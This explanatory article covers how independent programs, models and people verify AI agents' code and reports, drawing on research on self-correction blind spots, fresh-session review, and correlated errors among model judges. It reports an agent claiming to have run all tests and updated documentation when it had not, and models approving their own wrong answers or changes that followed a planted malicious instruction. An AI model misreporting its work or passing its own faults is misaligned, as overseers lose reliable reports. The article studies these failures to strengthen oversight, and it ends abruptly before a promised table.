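# Independent checking of AI agents' code and writing, and what to do when the verifier disagrees

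## What is an independent verifier, and what can it check?

An independent verifier is a program, language model or person that checks an AI agent's work without having helped produce it. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps. It reads files or web pages, runs commands, looks at the results and picks its next step, until it produces an output such as a code change or a report. Agents produce both faster than people can read them. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop*, a guide for engineers who use Claude models, says that when the signal that code works comes late, a person has to check everything the agent produced and becomes the bottleneck.

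Software engineering and publishing had separate testers, auditors and fact-checkers long before AI. The National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) used "independent verification and validation" to mean all checking not done by the developers.

### An Easter function and a one-page report

Suppose a calendar program has a function that returns the date of Western Easter for any year, and its maintainer asks an agent to make it handle Orthodox Easter as well. The agent finds the function, edits it, runs the existing tests, fixes whatever the edit broke, and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that someone must accept, or merge, before it becomes part of the program. The maintainer's request is the specification, the statement of what the output must do, but it omits which calendar to use. The function could give the Orthodox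 date on the Julian calendar, which most Orthodox churches use to compute the feast, or on the Gregorian calendar of everyday life. In 2480, for example, Orthodox Easter falls on 19 April in the Julian calendar and 5 May in the Gregorian. The agent chooses the Gregorian calendar, so its function returns 5 May for that year.

*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) includes an AI-written bug report that wrongly faults python-dateutil, a date library for the Python language, for placing Easter on 5 May 2480. The test behind the report required every Easter to fall in March or April, but the library was right because Orthodox Easter can fall in May on the everyday calendar, as it did on 5 May 2024. The test's code also catches and discards its own failures, so as printed it could never have failed, and the supposed bug shows up only in a separate script.

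A writing task has similar steps. Suppose a city official asks an agent for a one-page report on whether helmet laws for cyclists reduce head injuries, with a source for every factual claim. The agent searches, opens pages, takes notes, writes a draft, and delivers a page with nine citations. In one sentence, the agent writes that head injuries fell by 30 percent after such a law, but the cited study gives that figure for children only.

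Nobody can run this page as they can run the Easter function. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that unit tests give code a pass or a fail, while what counts as "comprehensive" or "well-sourced" in a report depends on what the reader needs it for. It suggests checking separately for groundedness, coverage and source quality: whether the sources support the claims, whether the key facts are there, and whether the sources are authoritative or merely the first that the search returned. The helmet sentence fails the groundedness check, even if the study is excellent.

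### Where a check can enter

The earliest checks happen while the agent is working. Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, recommends giving the agent something it can run that returns a pass or a fail, such as a test suite, a build, a linter (a program that looks for suspect patterns in code), or a screenshot to compare with a design. The agent runs the check, reads the result and tries again until it passes. Some systems check individual steps. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) compares verifiers that score several candidate next actions for a coding agent. A "blind" verifier gets the task history and the text of each action, and an "observation-aware" verifier also gets each action's output. In one case, the verifiers disagreed over whether the agent should patch the code immediately or first find out what the existing tests required it to preserve.

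When the agent presents its work as finished, a verifier can check the whole output. The verifier is often a new model session that gets the output without the conversation that produced it. In Anthropic's version, the reviewer sees only the diff (the lines that changed) and the criteria for judging it. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* describes a variant in which a separate grader agent applies a rubric (a written list of criteria) and sends failures back for rework.

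The last point for a check is before merging or publishing, after which any remaining fault reaches users or readers. For code, the owner usually does this check by reviewing the pull request. In Anthropic's account, the owner can concentrate on intent and risk because the test results come attached. For the helmet report, an editor or the official who asked for it does the check.

### Programs, models and people

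| Verifier | What it works from | What it returns | What it typically gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic check (compiler, test, link checker) | The code or file, and rules that someone fixed beforehand | Pass or fail, often with the failing input; the same answer each time | Misses faults that no rule covers; rejects right answers in an unexpected form |
| Model-based check | The output, plus whatever else it receives: specification, rubric, sources, record of the work | A verdict, a judgment on each criterion, or a list of faults; may vary between runs | Accepts partly met requirements; adds requirements of its own |
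| Person | Whatever they choose to open, run or ask about | Approval, rejection or comments | Misses faults in long outputs, or outside their time and expertise |

Deterministic checks are fast and repeatable and use few resources, but they can be unreliable because a wrong rule gives the same wrong answer every time. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write checking programs for 222 agent tasks, then ran the programs on solutions known to be right or wrong. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79.2 to 96.3 percent of the wrong solutions but accepted only 21.1 to 70.2 percent of the right ones. In one banking task, the program failed all nine right solutions because its list of permitted operations left out a harmless look-up that the task allowed. Established checks also have defects. The team dropped 45 of its 267 candidate tasks because of faults in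 the source benchmarks, 35 of them because one benchmark's software counted skipped tests as passes.

That last defect comes from counting a check that never ran as a pass. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) avoids it by sorting results into three groups: the check exposes an error, supports a pass, or yields no usable result. A crashed test belongs in the third group, as does the Easter test that discards its own failures, whatever it prints.

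A model-based verifier can check things nobody has written a rule for, such as whether a cited study supports a sentence. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, using 2,458 items that each paired an agent's output with one criterion. The model had to decide whether the output met the criterion. Its score was balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on met and unmet criteria, so guessing earns 50. The best model scored 94.7 on research reports and 89.4 on coding runs, about level with human annotators, who averaged 94.5 and 90.5 against the final agreed labels. Coding runs were much longer than reports, at about 49,000 tokens (word fragments) against 7,000, and their evidence was scattered over many steps. The team had removed ambiguous criteria beforehand, however, and everyday requests contain many of them.

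Peng and colleagues found that the best models made two main types of error. Sometimes a model treated a partly met criterion as fully met. For example, it might pass the helmet sentence because "30 percent" appears in the study. At other times it added a condition that wasn't in the criterion, as a reviewer would by failing the Easter function for not covering a third church's calendar.

People can check the widest range of things. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers read code, trace its execution and question the agent, and that tests capture only a narrow part of what they look for. But people's attention is scarce, and the same paper shows that agents' patches are consistently longer than the reference solutions, which makes them harder to check. Careful people also disagree sometimes. In the study by Peng and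 colleagues, two groups of annotators working separately gave the same label to 90.4 percent of the criteria, even after they had been trained and the vague criteria had been removed.

All of these verifiers need something to check the output against. NASA's *IV&V Overview* separates verification ("Are we building the product right?") from validation ("Are we building the right product?"). A test or a model that has only the maintainer's request can find where the output departs from that request. Finding out whether the calendar's users wanted Gregorian dates is validation, and it requires someone who knows what the users want or asks them.

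### Verdicts, findings and how to count them

A verdict is the verifier's decision to pass or fail the whole output. A finding is one specific fault that the verifier claims to have found. Many systems return both. *Discovery Agents for Real-Time Analytics* (2026) describes a verifier for generated code that reports an overall status and a list of issues, graded as errors, warnings or information. Errors block the code, and warnings let it through with caveats. A pass covers only the checks that took place. In the sample report, the status is "VALIDATED" although the entry for the runtime check is "false", presumably because the system runs the code only when it has sample data.

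The agent and the verifier disagree when the agent presents all or part of an output as right and the verifier marks it as wrong. If the verifier is wrong, its finding or failing verdict is a false alarm. The complaint about 5 May 2480 is a false alarm, whereas a complaint about the helmet sentence would be a real finding. Some false alarms result from how people word the request. Anthropic warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, and advises asking only for gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements.

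Now take a review of an output that contains 12 real faults. The reviewer makes 10 findings, of which 6 are real and 4 are false alarms. Precision is the share of findings that are real, and the catch rate, which researchers call recall, is the share of real faults that the reviewer found:

precision = 6 / 10 = 60%

recall = 6 / 12 = 50%

F1 combines them in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.50 / (0.60 + 0.50) ≈ 0.55, or 55%

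The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures. A reviewer who reported a single real fault and stopped would have 100 percent precision and about 8 percent recall. Their ordinary average is 54 percent, which looks nearly as good as the first review, but the F1 is only 15 percent. F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not suit a team for whom a missed fault does far more harm than ten wasted minutes.

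Outside a benchmark, nobody knows the total number of faults. A team can estimate precision by checking whether each finding is correct, but to measure recall it needs outputs whose faults someone has already planted or catalogued.

The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the verifier rejects, so a verifier that rejects 20 of 100 correct pull requests has a false alarm rate of 20 percent. This rate can't be calculated from the 4 false alarms among 10 findings, because they all concern one output, which was faulty. Catch rate can also be measured for whole outputs, as the share of wrong outputs that the verifier rejects.

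### Ways to be independent

A verifier's independence is a matter of degree. It can have its own conversation, model, reading of the specification, and evidence, and be free of any stake in the outcome, but few verifiers meet all five conditions.

The easiest way to make a verifier independent is to run it in a separate conversation, where it doesn't see the reasoning that led the agent to its solution. Anthropic gives this as the purpose of using a fresh-context reviewer. The evidence on agents that check their own work is relevant to how much this helps. Using a separate model makes the verifier more independent, though different models can still make the same errors.

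The verifier must go back to the original request and work out for itself what the request demands in order to have a separate reading of the specification. Tests often fail this condition. Wang and colleagues argue that when the same AI writes the code and the tests, the tests stop being independent evidence, and the user must check whether the tests, as well as the code, capture the intent. An agent that misread "Orthodox Easter" would write a test with the same misreading, and the test would pass. A separate reading can still be wrong, as the python-dateutil complaint shows.

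Separate evidence means the verifier opens the helmet study itself instead of relying on the agent's quotation, or runs the function instead of reading the agent's account of the run. For bug fixes, Anthropic's guide recommends writing a test that reproduces the bug, saving it before the repair begins, and blocking the agent from editing it. The guide calls passing this test proof that the bug is gone. That slightly overstates the result, since the test covers only the case someone thought to reproduce, but the agent can't have changed the test to fit its repair.

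Having no stake in the outcome is the oldest of the five concerns. NASA follows a standard from the engineering body IEEE that names three kinds of independence: technical, where the checkers use their own expertise to assess the product; managerial, where a separate organisation chooses what to examine and how; and financial, where the developers do not control the checkers' budget. The National Academies describe independence as freedom to work "without interference or restraint", and caution that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to cut checking when it matters most. A colleague who reviews the Easter change on the afternoon of a release has a separate mind and a separate reading of the request, but also has a strong reason to approve the change.

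An AI reviewer can also be independent in some ways but not others. Suppose the agent in the Easter case starts a fresh session of the same model, writes the reviewer's instructions ("check that the function returns the Gregorian date") and passes along its own test results. The reviewer works in a separate conversation, but it is the same model and its evidence comes from the agent. The agent's instructions have also already settled the one question that the maintainer left open.

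## Why not let the agent check its own work?

An agent can quickly reread its work before anyone else sees it, without a second system. In the Easter case, it could confirm that the function returns 5 May for 2480. But it would still assume, as it did when writing the function, that the maintainer wanted the Gregorian calendar, so it would probably approve the result. Anthropic has remarked that agents tend to praise their own work, and several experiments have measured how much more lenient models are with their own errors.

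Much of this research starts from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024), by Jie Huang and colleagues. They asked models to reconsider their answers to reasoning problems without any outside feedback. Accuracy often failed to improve, and sometimes it fell. The lack of feedback is essential to the result because, as *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points out, a model that improves its answer after a web search, a program run or someone else's comment hasn't shown that it can find its own mistakes. An agent that only rereads its diff has no outside feedback, unlike one that runs a test and repairs what failed. The models that Huang and colleagues tested are several generations old, and some newer ones do much better on mathematical slips.

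### Three possible causes

The same knowledge gap that causes an agent's error can keep the agent from noticing it. If the agent thinks that a date function must always return Gregorian dates, it will write the function that way and later judge it by the same belief. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one. It suggests a related explanation, that strong models make fewer careless slips, so the errors they do make may be deeper and harder for them to fix. This remains a hypothesis because the comparison included so few models.

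Anchoring is the influence of earlier information on later judgments. When the agent reviews the function, its reasons for choosing the Gregorian calendar are still in the conversation, so it could miss the problem even if it knows about both calendars.

The model may also judge the same text more leniently when it is labelled as the model's own. A chat model receives a conversation as a series of messages, each labelled as coming from the user, a tool or the model itself. Training may have taught it to examine the user's messages critically and to continue from its own.

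Researchers can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. If they move an error, word for word, from the model's turn to the user's and the model then catches it, the model had the knowledge it needed. If they give the work to a fresh session of the same model and hide who wrote it, any remaining leniency must come from something the two sessions share, such as a knowledge gap or a preference for the model's own style. Comparing the fresh session with the original shows whether starting afresh helps, but it can't separate the effect of anchoring on the earlier reasoning from the effect of the authorship label, because the fresh session removes both.

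### The same error under another label

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then let the model continue. The errors ranged from wrong answers to trivial questions to real mistakes in long mathematical solutions. Tsui's "blind spot" is the share of its accuracy that a model loses when the error is in its own turn:

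blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

For example, after Tsui retrained a small Llama model on 5,306 worked examples that included mistakes and their corrections, it reached the right answer on 55.6 percent of school maths problems when the error was the user's and 36.3 percent when the error was its own. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.363/0.556, or about 35 percent, down from 97 percent before the retraining. The average across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5 percent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89 percent, so the models evidently could correct these errors but usually didn't start to. Tsui attributes this to training data, which seldom includes a writer making a mistake and then fixing it.

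The software company Quilt claims in a 2026 blog post, without naming a study, that a model flags a mistaken claim far more often when the same words are labeled as someone else's. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that fits this description. They planted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and kept the problems on which the model continued without correcting it. They then told the model to audit its reasoning. In some conditions they also gave it an exact copy of the wrong step, presented as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory.

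The team tested 12 combinations of model and subject on 30 problems each. In 10 of them, at least one of the outside labels significantly raised the share of errors that the model explicitly rejected, and the best label raised it by 23 to 93 percentage points. When the copy came from memory, Llama-3.3-70B went from rejecting none of the wrong arithmetic steps to 87 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4 went from 53 to 93 percent.

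To test whether the copy helped only by pointing to the error, Chen and colleagues repeated the wrong step inside the model's own reasoning. Rejections rose by only about 7 points, which was not significant. General warnings didn't work well either. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 3 percent of the wrong steps when told that its previous thoughts might contain errors, compared with 17 percent after the ordinary audit instruction.

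However, these scores count only explicit rejections. The models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the wrong step, and relabelling did not significantly change the accuracy of their final answers. But a verifier's job is to report faults, and a fault that it corrects only in its own reasoning stays in the work.

Both experiments also relied mainly on planted errors, which the models could often recognise. Tsui ran a smaller test on errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When these errors were presented as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the relevant knowledge or for some other reason, but attributing the errors to someone else was not enough on its own to expose them.

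### A fresh session

Where a text appears in the conversation affects a model's rating of it much more than who the model is told wrote it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate insecure code in a fresh conversation and changed only the stated author. Average ratings usually differed by no more than half a point out of ten between code credited to the model itself and code credited to another model. Ratings shifted much more when a model judged code in the same conversation where it had just written it.

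The team measured this with fixes for real bugs in open-source projects, using the projects' tests to tell which fixes worked. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a passing fix gets a higher rating than a failing one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation 1. Ratings from a fresh conversation scored 0.99. The figure fell to 0.92 when the model rated its fix in the next turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in the same reply. The models mostly overrated their wrong fixes, while ratings of their correct ones changed less. In one test with insecure code, a model was five times as likely to approve a change that followed a planted malicious instruction when it reviewed the change in the original conversation.

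The label can't be the whole explanation. When Khullar and colleagues put another model's fix in the reviewer's own turn, AUROC stayed at 0.99, so the reviewer seems to have needed to write the fix itself to become lenient. That doesn't fit well with the results from Tsui and from Chen and colleagues, whose planted errors weren't the models' own work either. But the tasks differed, because a model that continues its own reasoning has to interrupt itself to correct a mistake, whereas Khullar and colleagues asked directly for a rating. They also used short exchanges, so the size of the effect in an agent session lasting several hours is unknown.

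*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared review sessions on code and writing. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 artifacts (Python functions, technical documents and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. The same model then reviewed them three times under each of four conditions. The table gives the F1 scores in percent.

| Review | What the reviewer had | Average | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
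|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The artifact only | 28.6 | 37.2 | 25.0 | 23.7 |
| One review in the same session | The full conversation | 27.1 | 25.7 | 28.6 | Excluded |
| Fresh session with the request | The artifact and the prompt that produced it | 23.8 | 23.8 | 20.8 | 26.9 |
| Second review in the same session | The full conversation and the first review | 21.7 | 18.7 | 22.5 | 23.9 |

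The fresh session did significantly better than a second pass in the same session (p = 0.004), but its lead over a single same-session review was not significant (p = 0.26). The paper's first version claimed that the fresh session ranked first in all three runs. Song withdrew that claim after rechecking the records, which show it first only in run 1. Song also excluded one same-session run because 92 percent of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so nobody could confirm that the model had produced them. With that run included, the lead over a single same-session review would have been significant.

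This is a single-author preprint with other weaknesses. The same-session reviews were in Korean, like the artifacts, while the fresh sessions answered in English. The program that matched findings to planted errors used Korean descriptions of those errors, so it may have undercounted the errors the English reviews found. The study can support choosing a fresh session for a second review, but it doesn't show that a fresh session beats one careful self-review.

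Even the fresh reviewer missed almost three quarters of the planted errors. Similarly, Song reports that a fresh session reviewing the draft of the paper itself found 15 errors but missed invented or incorrect author names in 7 of the 15 references. Another session found those later.

### Errors that survive a fresh session

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed both the conversation and the label, and models still favoured their own errors. They collected a fixed set of wrong answers from six open models to questions about medical images, such as where an abnormality lies. Each model then judged all the wrong answers in a fresh context, without knowing which model had produced them, for a total of 122,364 judgments. Because the task involved medical images, the figures may not carry over to code or prose.

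All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, after adjusting for how lenient each verifier was in general and how often the verifiers overall accepted each model's errors. If a verifier accepts half of other models' wrong answers, it would accept about 70 percent of its own at the low end of that range and about 90 percent at the high end.

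Jin and colleagues tested whether models favour their own answers simply because they prefer their own style, using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On average, the models favoured their own answers in both groups, but the preference was 7 percentage points stronger for wrong answers (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 12 points). General self-preference therefore can't account for the whole effect. Individual models varied widely, with the preference for wrong answers ranging from 7 points weaker to 26 points stronger than for right ones, so the average is a poor guide to any one model.

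The best evidence for a knowledge gap comes from a further test, in which the model solved the question again without seeing the proposed answer. In 79 percent of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it, and only about 8 percent of the new answers were correct. Jin and colleagues say they haven't identified the mechanism behind models' preference for their own errors. But anchoring to a first answer can't explain why a model makes the same mistake when that answer is hidden. Checking with another model may help if that model has different knowledge gaps.

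These errors also persisted when the models used their own verdicts to revise their answers. After five rounds, 67 to 96 percent of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had received the verifier's approval at some point. At most 6 percent had become right. Average accuracy fell slightly, from 41.2 to 38.6 percent.

A narrower question worked better. When the model's second answer differed from the one it had accepted, the team turned the difference into a specific question about the image. A fresh session answered that question without seeing either earlier answer, and its response determined whether the acceptance stood. This overturned 24 percent of the wrong acceptances and 12 percent of the right ones. For the helmet report, a comparable check would ask "Which age group does the 30 percent figure cover?" instead of "Is this sentence correct?" To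 answer, the model would have to look up the age group in the study, which would expose the error.

### Where reasoning models correct themselves

Developers train reasoning models to reason at length in writing before they answer, and these models correct many of their own mistakes as they go. Tsui found that their blind spots were small and sometimes negative, meaning that a model did better when the error was in its own turn. Chen and colleagues saw the same tendency in the reasoning model gpt-oss-20B, which rejected 77 percent of planted arithmetic errors after the audit instruction alone, leaving little room for a new label to help.

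*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) shows that a model's written reasoning doesn't always show when it corrects an error. On school maths problems with a planted error, R1 models reached the right answer in 55 to 78 percent of cases while the error stayed in their written reasoning. They corrected it openly in fewer than 6 percent. Qwen3-4B openly backtracked and recovered in 43 percent of the school problems and 82 percent of a harder set. A person who reads an agent's reasoning to see how it reached its result could therefore find a mistake that didn't affect the answer.

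All of these problems have a definite answer that the model can recompute. Approving finished work is a different task, and more reasoning may not help with it. Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the security risk of its own code, and found that more reasoning didn't consistently make it less lenient.

### What a self-check is good for

An agent's self-check is most useful when it brings in new evidence. Chen and colleagues note that in earlier studies where self-correction worked, the model usually had an outside signal, such as the result of running its code. So the agent should run the full test suite and fix any failures before handing over the Easter function. The maintainer then doesn't have to spend time on a change that breaks the existing calendar.

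The agent should attach the test output, because its summary may be wrong. Quilt's post describes an agent that said it had run the tests when it had run only two of the six, and said it had updated the documentation when it had changed only one of three places. This is an anecdote from a company blog, but the first mistake is easy to find with a test log and the second with a text search.

For the helmet report, the agent can reopen all nine sources and put the relevant passage beside each claim. That should catch dead links and miscopied numbers, and it gives the agent another chance to notice that the 30 percent figure covers only children. If the agent misses this again, the editor can still check the claim against the passage.

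Having the agent reread its work once is still worthwhile, even without new evidence. In Song's experiment, one review in the same session caught 28 percent of the planted errors, about as many as a review in a fresh session. A second review in the same session caught 23 percent, and only 21 percent of the problems it reported were real, so a team that wants another review should open a new session for it.

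The agent's hand-over note could still influence that session. Chen and colleagues found that models adopted a false claim from memory in 3 percent of cases by default, but in 70 percent when instructed to treat the memory as true and not verify it. The tests used arithmetic, but a note that the calendar question is settled could affect a code reviewer in the same way.

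## Does a different model make a more independent verifier?

A fresh session drops the old conversation but runs the same model, with the same gaps in its knowledge. Another company's model may have different gaps, and it helps most as a verifier if the two models tend to go wrong on different things. Engineers in the 1980s were already asking whether human programmers go wrong on different things.

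### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

N-version programming, which dates from 1978, tries to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program. A computer runs every version on each input and takes the majority's output as correct, so one of three versions can fail without doing harm as long as the other two are right. The method was expensive and mostly used in safety-critical systems, but The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap and that people have started to experiment with them.

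The method relies on the versions failing independently. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are unrelated, both will fail on only one input in a million. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

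Individually, the 27 programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99 percent of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, there would have been fewer than 130 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not once the computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. The shared faults occurred in programs from both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several of them.

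Knight and Leveson didn't attribute the shared errors to the specification, because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. Everyday requests aren't revised this way, so a vague one can add shared errors that their experiment largely excluded. For example, two models asked for the date of Orthodox Easter could both assume the Gregorian calendar.

The result comes from one application and short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately. The original paper claims only that the method may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it fails. It also questions some engineers' proposed shortcut of running two versions on huge numbers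 of inputs and assuming that an output was right whenever both agreed. A team that treats a second model's approval as proof makes the same assumption.

### Some tasks are harder than others

Programmers can work without any contact and still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, put this into a formula. Imagine everyone who might have written the program. The difficulty of an input is the share of their programs that would fail on it. If two programs come at random from this population, the chance that both fail on a particular input is its difficulty squared. Averaging over all inputs gives:

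chance that both fail = (mean failure rate)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is what we would expect if the programs failed independently. The second depends on how much difficulty varies from input to input. It is zero if all inputs are equally hard and positive otherwise, so leaving it out makes a pair of programs look safer than it is.

Suppose programs fail 40 percent of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half. The mean failure rate is 20 percent, so independence predicts that both will fail on 4 percent of tasks. But each half differs from the mean by 20 percentage points, which makes the variance 0.20², or 0.04:

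chance that both fail = 0.20² + 0.04 = 0.08, or 8%

The two programs can fail together only on the hard half of the tasks, where they do so 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent of the time. If the first program fails, the task must be hard, so the second program's chance of failing is 40 percent instead of 20.

Shared failures limit the benefit of voting even when programs rarely fail. Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that fail on about 2 inputs in 10,000, with some inputs harder than others to a degree they thought realistic. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would fail over 100,000 times less often than a single program. With the assumed variation in difficulty, the improvement was only about a hundredfold. Adding programs can even make the vote less reliable, because a larger panel is more likely to choose the wrong output on inputs where more than half of such programs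 fail.

The same thing can happen when one model votes several times. Peng and colleagues had the open model GPT-OSS-120B judge coding runs repeatedly. On about a fifth of the criteria, it was wrong more often than right, so adding votes made the wrong verdict more likely. With nine votes, its overall score was 3.6 points lower than with one.

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both programs come from the same population, rather like two sessions of the same AI model. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends their theory to programs developed by different methods and shows that this diversity makes joint failures less likely. In the formula, the variance is replaced by the covariance, which measures whether tasks that are hard for one method are also hard for the other.

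A second model adds independence only to the extent that different tasks are hard for it. Suppose the second program in the example comes from a different model that also fails on 20 percent of tasks. If the same half of the tasks is hard for both models, the two programs still fail together on 8 percent of tasks. If the second model's hard tasks are unrelated to the first's, they fail together on 4 percent. If the second model fails only on tasks that are easy for the first, they never fail together.

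### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared errors among more than 350 models. Much of their data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had answered wrongly and counted how often both had chosen the same wrong answer. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the rate was 42.3 percent, compared with 12.7 percent for random picks.

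Any two readers might share more errors than random picking would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But Kim and colleagues also found that agreement varied a lot between pairs of models. Models agreed more on their errors if they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers controlled for the other factors they had data on. On Helm, sharing a company was associated with about 2 percentage points more agreement, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with more than 5. So the best models, which a team would most want as verifiers, are also the most likely to share errors.

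Debugging may have a similar effect on programs. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing makes each version more reliable but can make the versions less diverse.

The 60 percent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the share of an agent's errors that a second model would miss. If the second model is also wrong on half of the questions that the agent gets wrong, it would repeat the agent's answer on 30 percent of the agent's errors and give a different wrong answer on another 20 percent. In the second case, the disagreement would still show that something was wrong.

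Kim and colleagues also used strong models' answers as the key for grading other models. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had missed. A weak verifier could raise false alarms about a stronger agent's work in the same way.

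### Nine judges worth two votes

Larger panels of models may also share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The label chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct.

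Kohli measured the panel's independence with a formula from survey sampling, which gives the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. If their errors are unrelated, r is 0 and every vote counts in full. If they always err on the same items, r is 1 and the whole panel is worth one vote. The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391:

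n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

At that correlation, two judges are worth 1.44 votes, and no panel of any size can be worth more than about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On 29 of the 51, they all chose the same wrong label. The panel was unanimous on 319 items, including these 29, so its unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Its majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of items, almost the same as the best single judge's 71.8 percent. On a second dataset, the best judge was right on 84.2 percent of items and the panel on 77.7 percent.

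Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. Pairs from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, and pairs from different families averaged 0.39. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel's effective number of votes fell to 1.93.

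Kohli also simulated judges that had the same individual error rates but voted independently. Their majority was right about 94 percent of the time, 22 points more than the real panel. Differences in difficulty accounted for only 6.8 percent of that gap. This seems to contradict Eckhardt and Lee, but Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, while in Eckhardt and Lee's theory it would be the share of models that fail. An item can be easy for people and hard for most models. For example, the judges used the label "contradiction" far too often, which accounted for 51 percent of the wrong labels on items that all nine got wrong.

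Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed. But that can't be the main explanation, because on a different test, where each pair had a fixed better answer, the panel was right 92.7 percent of the time and was still worth only 1.99 votes.

### Verifiers that make different mistakes

The judges in these experiments answered short questions, whereas a verifier usually has to check long work against a specification. Peng and colleagues found much less overlap in that setting when they compared the errors Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made in judging whether agents' outputs met particular criteria. On average, the models' sets of errors overlapped by 16.1 percent for research reports and 20.6 percent for coding runs. Peng and colleagues concluded that the errors depended more on the model than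 on how hard the criterion was.

The two main types of error are partial satisfaction (passing a partly met criterion) and requirement expansion (adding a condition). In one case of partial satisfaction, a criterion required a table row to include a study's title, the statistical test it used and a remark on industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B passed the row because it gave the market, the period and the main conclusion. In a case of requirement expansion, Claude Opus 4.7 failed a report that described a GitHub filter for copied public code, because the report hadn't explicitly called the filter a necessary safeguard.

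Models also differed in how strict they were. On coding runs, GPT-5.4 often treated optional steps as compulsory, while Gemini and Claude sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was more lenient and Claude was strict about facts and formatting. These tendencies help explain the low overlap in their errors. In partial satisfaction, the verifier marks an unmet criterion as met, and in requirement expansion it marks a met criterion as unmet, so the two errors can't occur on the same item. A strict model and a lenient one will therefore share few errors even if neither is very accurate.

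Peng and colleagues' result differs from Kohli's partly because of how overlap is measured. They don't give a formula, but the usual one divides the number of errors two models share by the number that either makes. That figure tends to be low when models rarely err, whether or not their errors are related. The table converts both results to the same terms, assuming this formula and equal error rates within each pair. The 8 percent error rate is a rough estimate from the three models' scores on research reports.

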